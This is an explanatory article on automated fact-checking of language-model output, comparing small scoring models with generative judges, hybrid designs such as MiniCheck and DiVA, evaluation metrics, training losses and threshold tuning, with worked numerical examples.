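# Checking facts with a small scoring model and a generative language model: when the pair beats a larger single model

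## What a factuality checker does and the two kinds of model it can use

A factuality checker decides whether a statement is true, or whether a particular text supports it. Most of the statements checked now come from large language models, which write fluently but sometimes make errors that researchers call hallucinations. A checker can block a false sentence before anyone reads it. Developers also use checkers to measure how accurate models are and to reward accurate answers during training.

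*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced a small checker of the same name, gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Running a large model for every check is expensive, so developers have tried giving part of the job to a much smaller model that only produces a score. A hybrid checker is a system in which a generative model and a small scoring model both contribute to the verdict.

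### From claim to verdict

A factuality checker compares a claim with evidence and returns a verdict. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) uses the example claim that Christopher Nolan directed the film *Inception*. If the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence describing *Inception* as a 2010 film that Nolan wrote and directed, the verdict is "supported". If the sentence named another director, the verdict would be "refuted", and if it dealt only with the film's budget, "not enough information". Many checkers merge these last two verdicts into one, "unsupported".

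The comparison is a form of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It is usually harder than in the *Inception* example. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a sentence saying that airlines argue weather and labour problems are beyond their control, while experts disagree. The sentence contains four atomic claims, each stating one fact. In the source transcript, the speaker who objects to the airlines' excuse disputes the point about labour but concedes the one about weather. Three of the claims are therefore supported, but the claim that experts disagree about weather is not, so the sentence as a whole is unsupported.

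*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to external sources and general knowledge. A checker that tests a summary against the article it summarises already has its evidence. Without a supplied document, the checker has to find its own evidence, and it can go wrong by finding the wrong page as easily as by misreading the right one. The same claim can also get different verdicts in the two settings. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states explicitly that if the supplied document does not entail a claim, the right verdict is "unsupported", even if the claim is true.

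Two collections of test claims recur in the research, one for each setting:

- FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built, has 185,445 claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences, and a checker must find the evidence in Wikipedia and answer supported, refuted or not enough information.
- LLM-AggreFact, as its own page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, describes it, joins 11 datasets in which every item is a claim, its supporting documents and a yes-or-no label.

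FEVER's labels are stricter than a casual reader might expect. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to answer "not enough information". Other claims need evidence from more than one page. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a checker needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that shows no county has more people.

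### Scorers and judges

A scorer is a discriminative model that reads the claim and evidence in one pass through the network and outputs a number or a class, with no written reasoning. A threshold turns the number into a verdict. *MiniCheck* sets the threshold at 0.5, so a score of 0.83 means "supported". Many builders start from an ordinary language model, replace its word output with a scoring head (a small layer that outputs a single number), and train it on labelled or ranked examples.

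A judge is a generative language model prompted or trained to write a verdict, usually with reasoning. It receives the same two texts plus instructions, then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the network. Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's answer.

Writing out the reasoning takes a lot of computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using models that checked proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems. Checking 32 solutions took their scorer 4.1 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. A judge that reasoned in writing took 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about 76 times as many. The judge was also a larger model, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with the scorer's 1.5 billion, so the writing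 accounts for only part of the difference.

A judge costs more to run than a scorer, but unlike a scorer it can plan a search, work through several steps and explain its verdict. Huang, Yang and Arase (2026) point out in *DiVA* that a scorer also performs worse when it isn't given outside knowledge. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the usual complaints about judges: they may favour their own output, they can hallucinate while checking for hallucinations, and their results are hard to reproduce.

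The line between the two blurs when a generative model never gets to write its answer. *IntroConformal* (2026), a paper about models that describe images, asks the model whether a statement is true, yes or no, and reads off the probability of each word in the first position of the reply:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The model produces this number in one pass without writing out any reasoning, so it is working as a scorer, even though its makers trained it to generate text. The method needs the word probabilities, which vendors may not provide. When Do Rosario and Atef requested them from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model of 2026, the interface rejected the request. One can still ask such a model to state its confidence in words, but Do Rosario and Atef decline to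 compare that figure with a scorer's probability because, they argue, the two do not estimate the same thing.

Their use of GPT-6 Astra also makes the distinction between the two kinds of model less clear, because this generative model wrote very little. The prompt ruled out written reasoning, and at the low effort setting the model returned an average of ten tokens per claim. This matters for interpreting their results, because nobody tested how the model would have done if asked to reason.

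### Four ways of joining them

Researchers have combined generative models and scorers in four main ways:

- Search then score: a generative model finds and condenses the evidence, and a scorer turns the result into a number, as in Huang and colleagues' DiVA.
- Choose among proposed verdicts: a generative model writes several candidate verdicts (sixteen per claim in Dixit and Pandey's system) and a scorer picks one.
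- Average two signals: the checker combines a scorer's output with a measure of how uncertain the generative model was when it wrote the claim, an approach that Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested.
- Escalate: a cheap scorer decides most claims and passes only some to a large judge, which is the arrangement Do Rosario and Atef studied.

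### How researchers measure a checker

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when most claims are true. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are supported and 10 are not. A checker that approves everything is 90% accurate but useless. A checker that approves 81 of the 90 supported claims and catches 5 of the 10 unsupported ones is clearly better, but its accuracy is only 86%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. The second checker gets (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%, and the one that approves everything gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. On LLM-AggreFact, researchers compute balanced accuracy for each dataset and then average the results, so that each dataset counts equally regardless of its size.

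Macro F1 serves a similar purpose. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (of the claims the checker put in the class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the claims that belong there, the share it found), so it is low if either is low. The second checker has an F1 of 0.92 on supported claims but only 0.42 on unsupported claims, because it flagged 14 claims and was right about 5. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.67. The checker that approves everything gets 0.47. Jacovi and colleagues saw a similar result while choosing prompts for their judges, on a test set where about 87% of responses were faithful to their document. With one prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, approved 98% of the unfaithful responses, which gave it an accuracy of 84% but a macro F1 of 0.47.

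The choice of measure can even decide the winner. On one set of 495 LLM-AggreFact claims, Do Rosario and Atef found GPT-6 Astra ahead of a commercial scorer called Jev on balanced accuracy, 73.8 to 73.3, and behind it on plain accuracy, 78.4 to 79.8. Jev approves more claims, and plain accuracy rewards that when 60% of the claims are supported. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. (Both authors work for a company, CustomGPT.ai, that sells AI products.)

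All of these measures need a verdict, so they depend on the threshold, whereas the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is independent of it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

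Some tests ask a checker to rank several answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues use three answers, one correct, one incorrect and one in between. Precision@1 is the share of questions for which the checker puts the best answer first. Kendall's tau measures the whole order. It is the number of pairs ranked correctly minus the number ranked the wrong way round, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. Three answers make three pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. Tau is the same whether the checker swaps the first and second answers or the second and third, but only the first of these swaps lowers Precision@1.

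Calibration is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are right, and it matters whenever someone acts on the confidence figure itself. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim given 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. If seven of ten verdicts at 0.9 are right, the gap is 0.2, and if six of ten at 0.6 are right, there is no gap, so the ECE for all twenty is 0.1. The result depends somewhat on the bins, and Jev's ECE was 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen. A checker can also have a low ECE without being able to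 tell supported claims from unsupported ones. If 60% of claims are supported, a checker that answers 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero.

### What "better than a larger model" can mean

When a hybrid beats a larger model, it does so under certain conditions, and papers differ a good deal in which conditions they keep the same for both systems.

A hybrid can be compared with a single model that has the same number of parameters or more. Dixit and Pandey report that their 8-billion-parameter hybrid scored above Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model they ran without the same fine-tuning. It scored below the figures they cite from earlier papers for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, both from 2023. Parameter counts do not show how many times a model runs. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so generating sixteen candidate verdicts with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation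 as generating one verdict of the same length with a 128-billion-parameter model. A hybrid can therefore score well above a single model of its own size and still be the less efficient choice. Comparing sizes with closed models is often impossible because their makers do not publish parameter counts.

A comparison at equal total compute must count the compute used to generate candidates as well as to check them. Montgomery and colleagues made this comparison in mathematics. They compared a hybrid, which combines a scorer with a vote among the sampled solutions, with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge from 2025 trained for the task. With Heimdall at its best setting, checking each solution twice, the hybrid did better up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, and Heimdall did better above that. The hybrid's checking uses less compute, which leaves more for generating solutions, and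 a checker can pick a correct answer only if one has been generated. Past a certain point, though, further solutions add little, and the compute is better used for careful checking. The exact crossover point is unlikely to carry over to fact-checking, where evidence matters more than the number of attempts, but which method is better may well depend on the compute budget there too.

A fair comparison also needs equal training data and equal search, and most published comparisons are probably weakest here. Huang and colleagues gave the generative rivals of their hybrid the same base model and the same search, but trained only the systems with a scoring head. Their result therefore mixes the effect of the design with the effect of the training. *EAVer* (2026) shows the problem with unequal search, though its system is not a hybrid. Its 8-billion-parameter judge, trained to search, reached a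 macro F1 of 74.05 on a benchmark of long answers, against 72.21 for Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no search tool. The comparison doesn't show how Claude Opus 4.8 would have done with one. Su and colleagues were more careful about search and gave every evidence-based checker the same search method and the same copy of Wikipedia.

A few worked examples in the prompt can make a generative model better at checking facts. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gave twelve language models nine examples each, and all but one improved. They criticize earlier studies for often leaving out such examples, and so comparing a scorer trained on tens of thousands of examples with language models that had seen none.

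A result under one set of conditions is weak evidence about another. Suppose a trained 8-billion-parameter hybrid beats an untrained 70-billion-parameter judge. Training the judge on the same examples or giving it a search tool might close the gap. A tight budget could favor the hybrid, if it needs only one short generation per claim and the judge writes a page. Someone choosing a checker needs to know which of these comparisons a paper made and against which model, because beating the GPT-4 of 2023 doesn't show that a hybrid would beat the judges available in late 2026.

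## How the small scoring model is built and what it can learn

Small scoring models differ little in how they turn two texts into one number. Their accuracy depends much more on the examples they learn from and on how much text they rate at once.

### From two texts to one number

The scorer joins the claim and the evidence into one sequence of tokens. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and revises these lists layer by layer, so that the list for a word in the claim comes to reflect the words in the evidence. One list from the last layer then represents the whole input. In an encoder, where each list can include information from every token, this is usually the list for a special token at the start. In a model built to generate text, a token's list can include information only from that token and earlier ones, so builders usually use the last token's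 list, the only one that reflects the whole input.

The scoring head multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Suppose the list has only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, and the constant is −0.35. The raw score is:

(0.5 × 0.8) + (−1.2 × 0.3) + (2.0 × 0.4) − 0.35 = 0.49

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then maps the raw score to a number between 0 and 1. Here, σ(0.49) = 0.62. Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the head is still a tiny part of the network. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 parameters, while the whole network may have billions. A scorer that chooses among three verdicts, as FEVER requires, has a separate set of weights for each and converts the three raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

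### Training on labels and training on pairs

A new head starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training usually uses cross-entropy loss, which requires claims labelled as supported or unsupported. The loss for each claim is −ln p, where p is the probability the scorer gave to the correct label. If the claim that scored 0.62 is supported, the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.48. If it is unsupported, the correct label got only 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, so a score of 0.99 for an unsupported claim gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights step by step, normally throughout the network and not just in the head.

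Some data show only that one answer is better than another, without saying whether either is right. A pairwise loss can use such data. It takes the scores of the better and the worse answer and penalises the scorer if the gap between them is too small. The margin ranking loss sets a required gap, m:

loss = max(0, m − (better score − worse score))

Suppose the better answer scores 0.62, the worse one scores 0.58, and the margin is 0.1. The gap is 0.04, so the loss is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. The order is already right, but the loss is still positive because the scores are too close. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and this pair of answers no longer affects training. Huang and colleagues train DiVA's scoring head with this loss.

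The Bradley-Terry loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

loss = −ln σ(better score − worse score)

For the same pair, σ(0.04) is 0.51, so the model gives the two orderings almost equal probability. The loss is about 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a tie. This loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so even well-separated pairs have a small effect. It works better on raw scores than on scores between 0 and 1, where the gap cannot exceed 1 and the loss cannot drop below 0.31.

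The figures 0.06 and 0.67 are on different scales, so they aren't evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss is stricter. A small change in the gap gives a more informative comparison. Widening the gap by 0.01 lowers the margin loss by 0.01 and the Bradley-Terry loss by about 0.005.

Both losses depend only on the difference between the scores. A pair scored 0.22 and 0.18 has the same loss as one scored 0.62 and 0.58. A scorer trained only on pairs can therefore rank answers well without having a natural cutoff between supported and unsupported ones. Turning its scores into verdicts requires using labelled claims to choose a cutoff.

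Judges can also be trained on pairs of answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) trained a judge with 0.6 billion parameters by pairing its own wrong answers with correct ones from a larger model. Their loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but uses the log probability of the whole written answer, multiplied by a constant, instead of a head's score.

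### What the head adds to a judge's "yes" or "no"

A judge can produce a continuous score too, calculated from its probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) added up the probabilities of five ways of writing a positive answer ("A", "a", "Yes", "yes" and "YES"), did the same for the negative answer, and then applied the "Yes" against "No" formula to the two totals. If the model produced none of these answers, they set the score to 0.5.

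Mathematically, this readout is very close to a scoring head. A generative model's output layer has a set of weights for every word in its vocabulary and computes a raw score for each word just as a head would. With one word for each answer, all the other words cancel out of the formula:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = σ(raw score of "Yes" − raw score of "No")

In the earlier example, with 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the raw scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, and σ(1.10) gives the same 0.75. The readout therefore returns the same number as a separate scoring head whose weights are the "Yes" weights minus the "No" weights.

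The head itself therefore adds little. Its practical advantages are that it doesn't depend on which answer words the builder picked, or on the model replying with one of them. Prompt wording can affect a readout considerably. Guan and colleagues tried four wordings on sentences from model-written paragraphs. The correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human judgments had a standard deviation of 0.057 across the four, compared with 0.017 for Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters. A readout's advantage is that it works before anyone has trained it on labelled claims.

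Training makes a larger difference, but it doesn't always help. Guan and colleagues tested the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 with a readout and no further training. They also fine-tuned it into two classifiers, one on FEVER and one on FM2, a set of claims from a game in which players try to fool each other. All three received evidence from the same Wikipedia search. The figures are correlations with human judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement.

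| Test claims | Readout, no further training | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.858 | 0.905 (trained on FEVER) |
| FM2 | 0.616 | 0.591 (trained on FM2) |
| Sentences completed by language models | 0.754 | 0.642 (trained on FEVER) |
| Sentences from model-written paragraphs | 0.556 | 0.465 (trained on FEVER) |

Fine-tuning improved results on FEVER but worsened them on text written by language models, which is what most factuality checkers now have to check. The readout and the fine-tuned classifier both started from Flan-T5, which had already been trained on more than 1,800 tasks. The classifier seems to have lost some of the general ability from that training as it got better at one kind of claim.

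The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, again with a readout, was about as accurate as the small classifier on FEVER (93.8% against 94.6%) and more accurate on FM2 (82.0% against 77.0%). It also beat GPT-3.5 on both. The results are from 2023. Guan and colleagues had to approximate GPT-3.5's score from the five most likely words because the interface returned no others.

To measure the effect of the head alone, one would have to train the same model twice on the same examples, once with a head and once with a readout. The closest comparison comes from research on classifiers in general, which began with much simpler models.

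### How much labelled data a direct classifier needs

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) uses "generative" in a narrower sense than is usual for language models. Its generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which class best explains a new input. A discriminative classifier directly learns the probability of each class given the input.

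They compared a matched pair, naive Bayes and logistic regression, which both separate the classes with a linear boundary. Naive Bayes is generative and assumes that the features of an input are independent of one another within each class. Logistic regression is discriminative and amounts to the scoring head described above with no network underneath. Given unlimited data, logistic regression ends with an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes, because it is trained to find the best linear boundary, while naive Bayes uses the one its independence assumption implies.

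Naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with far fewer training examples than logistic regression needs to get close to its own. With n features, logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to n, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n, because it estimates each feature's frequency separately. A moderate number of examples is enough to estimate one frequency well, and the number needed to estimate them all well at once grows very slowly with n. Going from a thousand features to a million would multiply the number of examples by a thousand for logistic regression but only double it for naive Bayes. The proof for naive Bayes relies on conditions that hold, for instance, if most features carry information about the class and are independent within it.

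The generative classifier therefore does better with few training examples, and the discriminative one does better with many. Ng and Jordan found this pattern in most of 15 small datasets. In a few, logistic regression never caught up, mainly where there was little training data. Xue and Titterington (2008), in their *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, challenged the finding with experiments and simulations, so the pattern is better treated as a common tendency than as a law.

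The theory applies only loosely to fact-checking, because a judge predicts the verdict from the claim and evidence, as a scorer does, rather than estimating how likely those texts would be if the verdict were "supported". It may still be true here that a model with broad knowledge of text needs few labelled claims, and that a model trained directly on verdicts can overtake it once there are enough labels.

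Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained five types of classifier on nine datasets, using three network sizes and seven amounts of training data, from 128 examples to the full set. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs. The discriminative type was an encoder with a classification head, trained with cross-entropy. The others included an autoregressive model, which learns to predict each next word of a text given its label; a diffusion model, which learns to restore text that noise has gradually erased; and a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words.

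The winner depended on the size of the network as well as the amount of data:

- With one layer, every type was close to random guessing on small training sets, and only the encoder with a head kept improving as the data grew.
- With six layers, the diffusion model did best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on large ones, as Ng and Jordan's theory would suggest.
- With twelve layers, the autoregressive and diffusion models led on small training sets, and the masked language model was best on all nine datasets when it had the full data.

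The twelve-layer result is relevant to scoring heads because of the masked language model. This model classifies a text by appending "The label is" and a blank, then picking the label word that best fits the blank. At full size, this readout beat a head on a similar network with the same labelled examples. Kasa and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training on hidden words, which teaches the model about language in general.

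That explanation limits how far the result applies to factuality scorers. Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so the encoder with a head had learned only from labels. A practical scorer starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text, so the advantage of the masked language model would probably shrink or disappear. The tasks were also ordinary text classification, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and none required comparing one text with another.

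Kasa and colleagues also found two advantages for the encoder. On a set of film reviews with five grades, its predicted probabilities were well calibrated at every amount of training data, whereas the masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. Larger networks were no better calibrated than small ones, and sometimes worse. The encoder also tolerated more damage to the text. At twelve layers, 51% of the words could be deleted before it lost a tenth of its F1 score, compared with 34% for the masked language model and 38% for the autoregressive one.

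### MiniCheck and its synthetic errors

Labelling real language-model errors to train a scorer is slow and expensive, so in 2024 *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 generate the training examples. The method is a hybrid only in training, because the finished scorer runs without GPT-4.

One of its two methods starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
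2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For "the bridge opened in 1932", one sentence might say that the bridge opened a year after the town hall burned down, and the other that the town hall burned down in 1931.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences missing. These should no longer support the claim, and GPT-4 checks that the remaining information really is insufficient.
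5. The atomic claims are recombined in every possible way to make shorter claims. Three atomic claims give seven combinations, and each document supports some of them and not others.

The other method starts from real documents, so that the scorer also trains on natural text. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence, which becomes a claim. The builders then delete the document's sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 check which parts of the claim are still supported. They also pair each claim with the other two thirds of the document, which may partly support it.

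Both methods produce nearly identical inputs with opposite labels. To do well on such data, a scorer has to check each fact, which earlier scorers often failed to do. It can't rely on the claim and the document sharing a topic or many words.

The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. The builders added 21,000 from ANLI, an older collection of difficult NLI examples, and trained three models with cross-entropy. The best, a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, which then had ten datasets. GPT-4 got 75.3% and Claude 3 Opus, another leading model of early 2024, got 74.1%. The large models had instructions but no worked examples or training for the task. Seo and colleagues criticize this kind of mismatch.

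The result depends mostly on the training data. When trained on the ANLI examples without the synthetic ones, the same model fell to 59.9%. A scorer with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million ordinary NLI examples, reached only 61.0%. Careful construction of the synthetic data also mattered. Models trained on a simpler version, for which GPT-4 was simply asked to write supporting and unsupporting texts, did not learn to combine sentences or check every fact. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, they agreed with only about four in five of the labels.

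In *MiniCheck*, checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the scorer and $107 with GPT-4, a ratio of about 450, which the paper rounds down to "400 times". These figures exclude the cost of having GPT-4 write the training data. The ratio also depends on GPT-4's 2024 price. GPT-3.5 checked the same claims for $4.75, only about 20 times the scorer's cost, with a balanced accuracy of 69.6%. Because the ratio is much smaller with a cheaper model, the 400-fold saving shouldn't be applied to models available now.

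Later work supports the accuracy claim for that generation of models. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested MiniCheck and GPT-4o on human-labelled claims from biographies, and found accuracies of 83.1% for MiniCheck and 84.3% for GPT-4o. Newer specialised checkers include a MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters; FactCG, a 2025 classifier that also learns from synthetic data; and Jev, the commercial scorer that Do Rosario and Atef tested in 2026.

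### How narrow the scorer's task must be

MiniCheck rates one sentence against one document. Rating a whole response at once would take even less computation, and *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this. It started from VeriScore, a slow pipeline that extracts each checkable claim, searches for evidence and judges the claim. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches for an average response.

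Rajendhran and colleagues' successful replacement is a generative model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the response and about 4,000 tokens of search results, then writes a list of claims with a verdict on each. Its overall scores for responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. To avoid having to generate the list, they also trained a version with a scoring head that predicted the overall score directly. They tried a head that read only the last token's hidden state and another that learned to weigh the states of all tokens. They started from both the original model and the one already trained to list claims, and also tried training the head and the list-writing together. They abandoned the idea after the best version scored 75% of responses correctly on the training data, 55% on the validation data and 45% on the test data.

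A drop from 75% to 45% means that the model had largely memorised its training examples. The overall score is hard to learn because it combines two things in one number: the share of claims that are supported and a measure of whether the response makes enough claims. Suppose a typical response makes 16 claims. A response with 20 claims, 12 of them supported, gets 0.75, and one with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, gets 0.74. The head is trained on almost the same number for both, although the first response has many unsupported claims and the second makes too few claims. To predict the score, the network has to find the claims, compare each with the right part of the evidence, count the results and combine the counts, all in one pass and without writing down intermediate results.

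The shortage of labels probably made this worse. The training data with this kind of evidence contained 4,860 responses with an average of 20 claims each, so a model that writes the list learns from roughly 97,000 verdicts, while a head that rates whole responses learns from 4,860 numbers. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because training on both tasks together didn't fix the head's poor results. This was a side experiment by one team, and a larger dataset or a better design might improve the results.

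Language models used as judges also score long texts less accurately. Guan and colleagues asked the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 to score whole paragraphs of about four sentences, and its scores correlated at 0.45 with the share of sentences that people had found to be true. When they had it score each sentence separately and averaged the results, the correlation rose to 0.79. The same change raised the correlation for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT from 0.53 to 0.68. Part of the gain came from better evidence, since each sentence got its own search. The test also covered only 93 paragraphs.

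Cutting the text into pieces smaller than a sentence doesn't necessarily help. In *MiniCheck*, splitting each sentence into its atomic claims and checking them one by one lowered the best scorer's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3% and increased the number of checks by a factor of two to four. The scorer had already learned in training to handle several facts in a sentence. A sentence seems to be about the right size for this kind of scorer, provided it makes sense by itself and one document contains all the evidence. FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots fails the last condition because it needs evidence from two pages. A scorer that reads the pages separately would find the claim unsupported by either, so something else has to combine them first.

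The scoring model is also limited to claims that can be checked with short reasoning. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck the claim that water boils at 100°C and a document saying that it boils at 212°F, and MiniCheck labelled the claim unsupported. A 1-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning first stated that 100°C equals 100°F, but then converted the temperature correctly and reached the right answer. Writing out the steps does not guarantee a correct answer, however, and both models were close to random guessing on a set of mathematical claims.

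Such failures hardly affect a scorer's benchmark results. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact and sorted the explanations by type. In most cases, GPT-4o-mini only had to find a passage that matched or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checking made up no more than about 0.9% of cases in any of the datasets. They discarded the fifth of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label, which probably removed many of the harder ones. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is mainly evidence that a model can match a claim to a passage.

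### Why thresholds need retuning

A scorer can rank claims correctly and still give wrong verdicts. Suppose that in one dataset the supported claims score 0.9 and 0.8, and the unsupported ones score 0.3 and 0.2. In a second dataset, the supported claims score 0.45 and 0.40, and the unsupported ones score 0.10 and 0.05. The ranking is perfect in both, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a balanced accuracy of 100% on the first dataset and 50% on the second, where it rejects every claim.

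Guan and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER, where about half of the test claims were true, and then used it on sentences from model-written paragraphs, of which only 27% were true. It still ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.88 of the much larger Flan-T5. But it accepted far too many sentences. It accepted 93% of the true ones, but only 36% of all the sentences it accepted were true. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.029 on FEVER to 0.389. A higher threshold would have rejected many of the false sentences it accepted, without further training.

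Ye and colleagues regard the need for a separate threshold on each dataset as a basic weakness of scorers, and it is one of their reasons for preferring a judge that writes "true" or "false". How serious the weakness is depends on the scorer. *MiniCheck* compares a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds chosen for each dataset on a separate set of labelled claims. These are the average balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact:

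| Scorer | Fixed threshold | Tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV (2022) | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| AlignScore (2023) | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| MiniCheck, 770M, without synthetic data | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| MiniCheck, 770M | 74.7 | 75.1 |

Tuning added about nine points each to SummaC-CV, an older scorer, and to the MiniCheck model trained without its synthetic data, but only 0.4 to the full MiniCheck model. Training on varied, closely matched examples seems to have made the scores mean nearly the same thing across datasets. Because tuning uses labelled claims from the test domain, comparing a tuned scorer with a judge that gets none can unfairly favour the scorer.

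Tuning the threshold requires labeled claims from every new domain, and a threshold chosen on a small sample may be worse than the original. For the full MiniCheck model, tuning raised the result on one dataset of Wikipedia claims from 72.2% to 75.0% but lowered it on four of the other nine datasets.

The right threshold also depends on how many documents the scorer reads. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, so every extra document is another chance to approve a false claim. If the scorer approved 5% of false claims on each document, and these errors were independent, it would approve 23% of them with five documents. A threshold tuned on single documents would then be too low for a checker that retrieves five web pages.

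## A generative model searches and a scoring head gives the verdict

When the evidence for a claim is spread over two pages, a generative model can look up both and summarize what they establish together. A scorer can then rate the claim against that summary. DiVA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, divides the work this way.

### How DiVA reaches a score

DiVA rates answers to questions. Its generative part is an open model of modest size, either Qwen2.5-7B from 2024 or Qwen3-4B from 2025, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. The model finds evidence by agentic search, a loop with three steps:

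1. Think: the model works out what it still needs to know and writes a search query.
2. Search: a program runs the query on Google and returns ten snippets, or runs it on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages.
3. Observe: the model reads the results and either plans another query or declares that it has enough.

After a few rounds, the search record is long and much of it is irrelevant, so the same model compresses it. For each answer, the model lists the useful facts and reasons step by step about whether the answer is right. The scorer then takes the question, the answer and the compressed record, and outputs one number.

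The scorer is a second version of the same model, with a scoring head in place of its word output. Huang and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, so storing the scorer takes little additional space. Running it still takes a pass through billions of parameters. DiVA also writes roughly as much text as a judge that searches, so any advantage it has is in accuracy rather than computation.

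One example in the paper asks for the famous bridge in the city where the composer of the opera *La costanza trionfante* was born. The candidate answers, from best to worst, are "Ponte di Rialto", "Venice", and a sentence that names the Ponte Vecchio.

DiVA first searches Wikipedia for the opera's composer. One passage lists the opera among Antonio Vivaldi's works of 1716. To check that this is the right opera, the model repeats the query on Google, which confirms it. Two more Google searches establish that Vivaldi came from Venice and that the city's most famous bridge is the Rialto. The model then stops searching and writes three compressed records, one for each answer, all containing much the same facts. The scorer uses these records to give 0.44 to "Ponte di Rialto", 0.35 to "Venice" and 0.21 to the Ponte Vecchio, which is the right order. A judge working from memory put the Ponte Vecchio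 first because it mistakenly placed that bridge in Venice instead of Florence.

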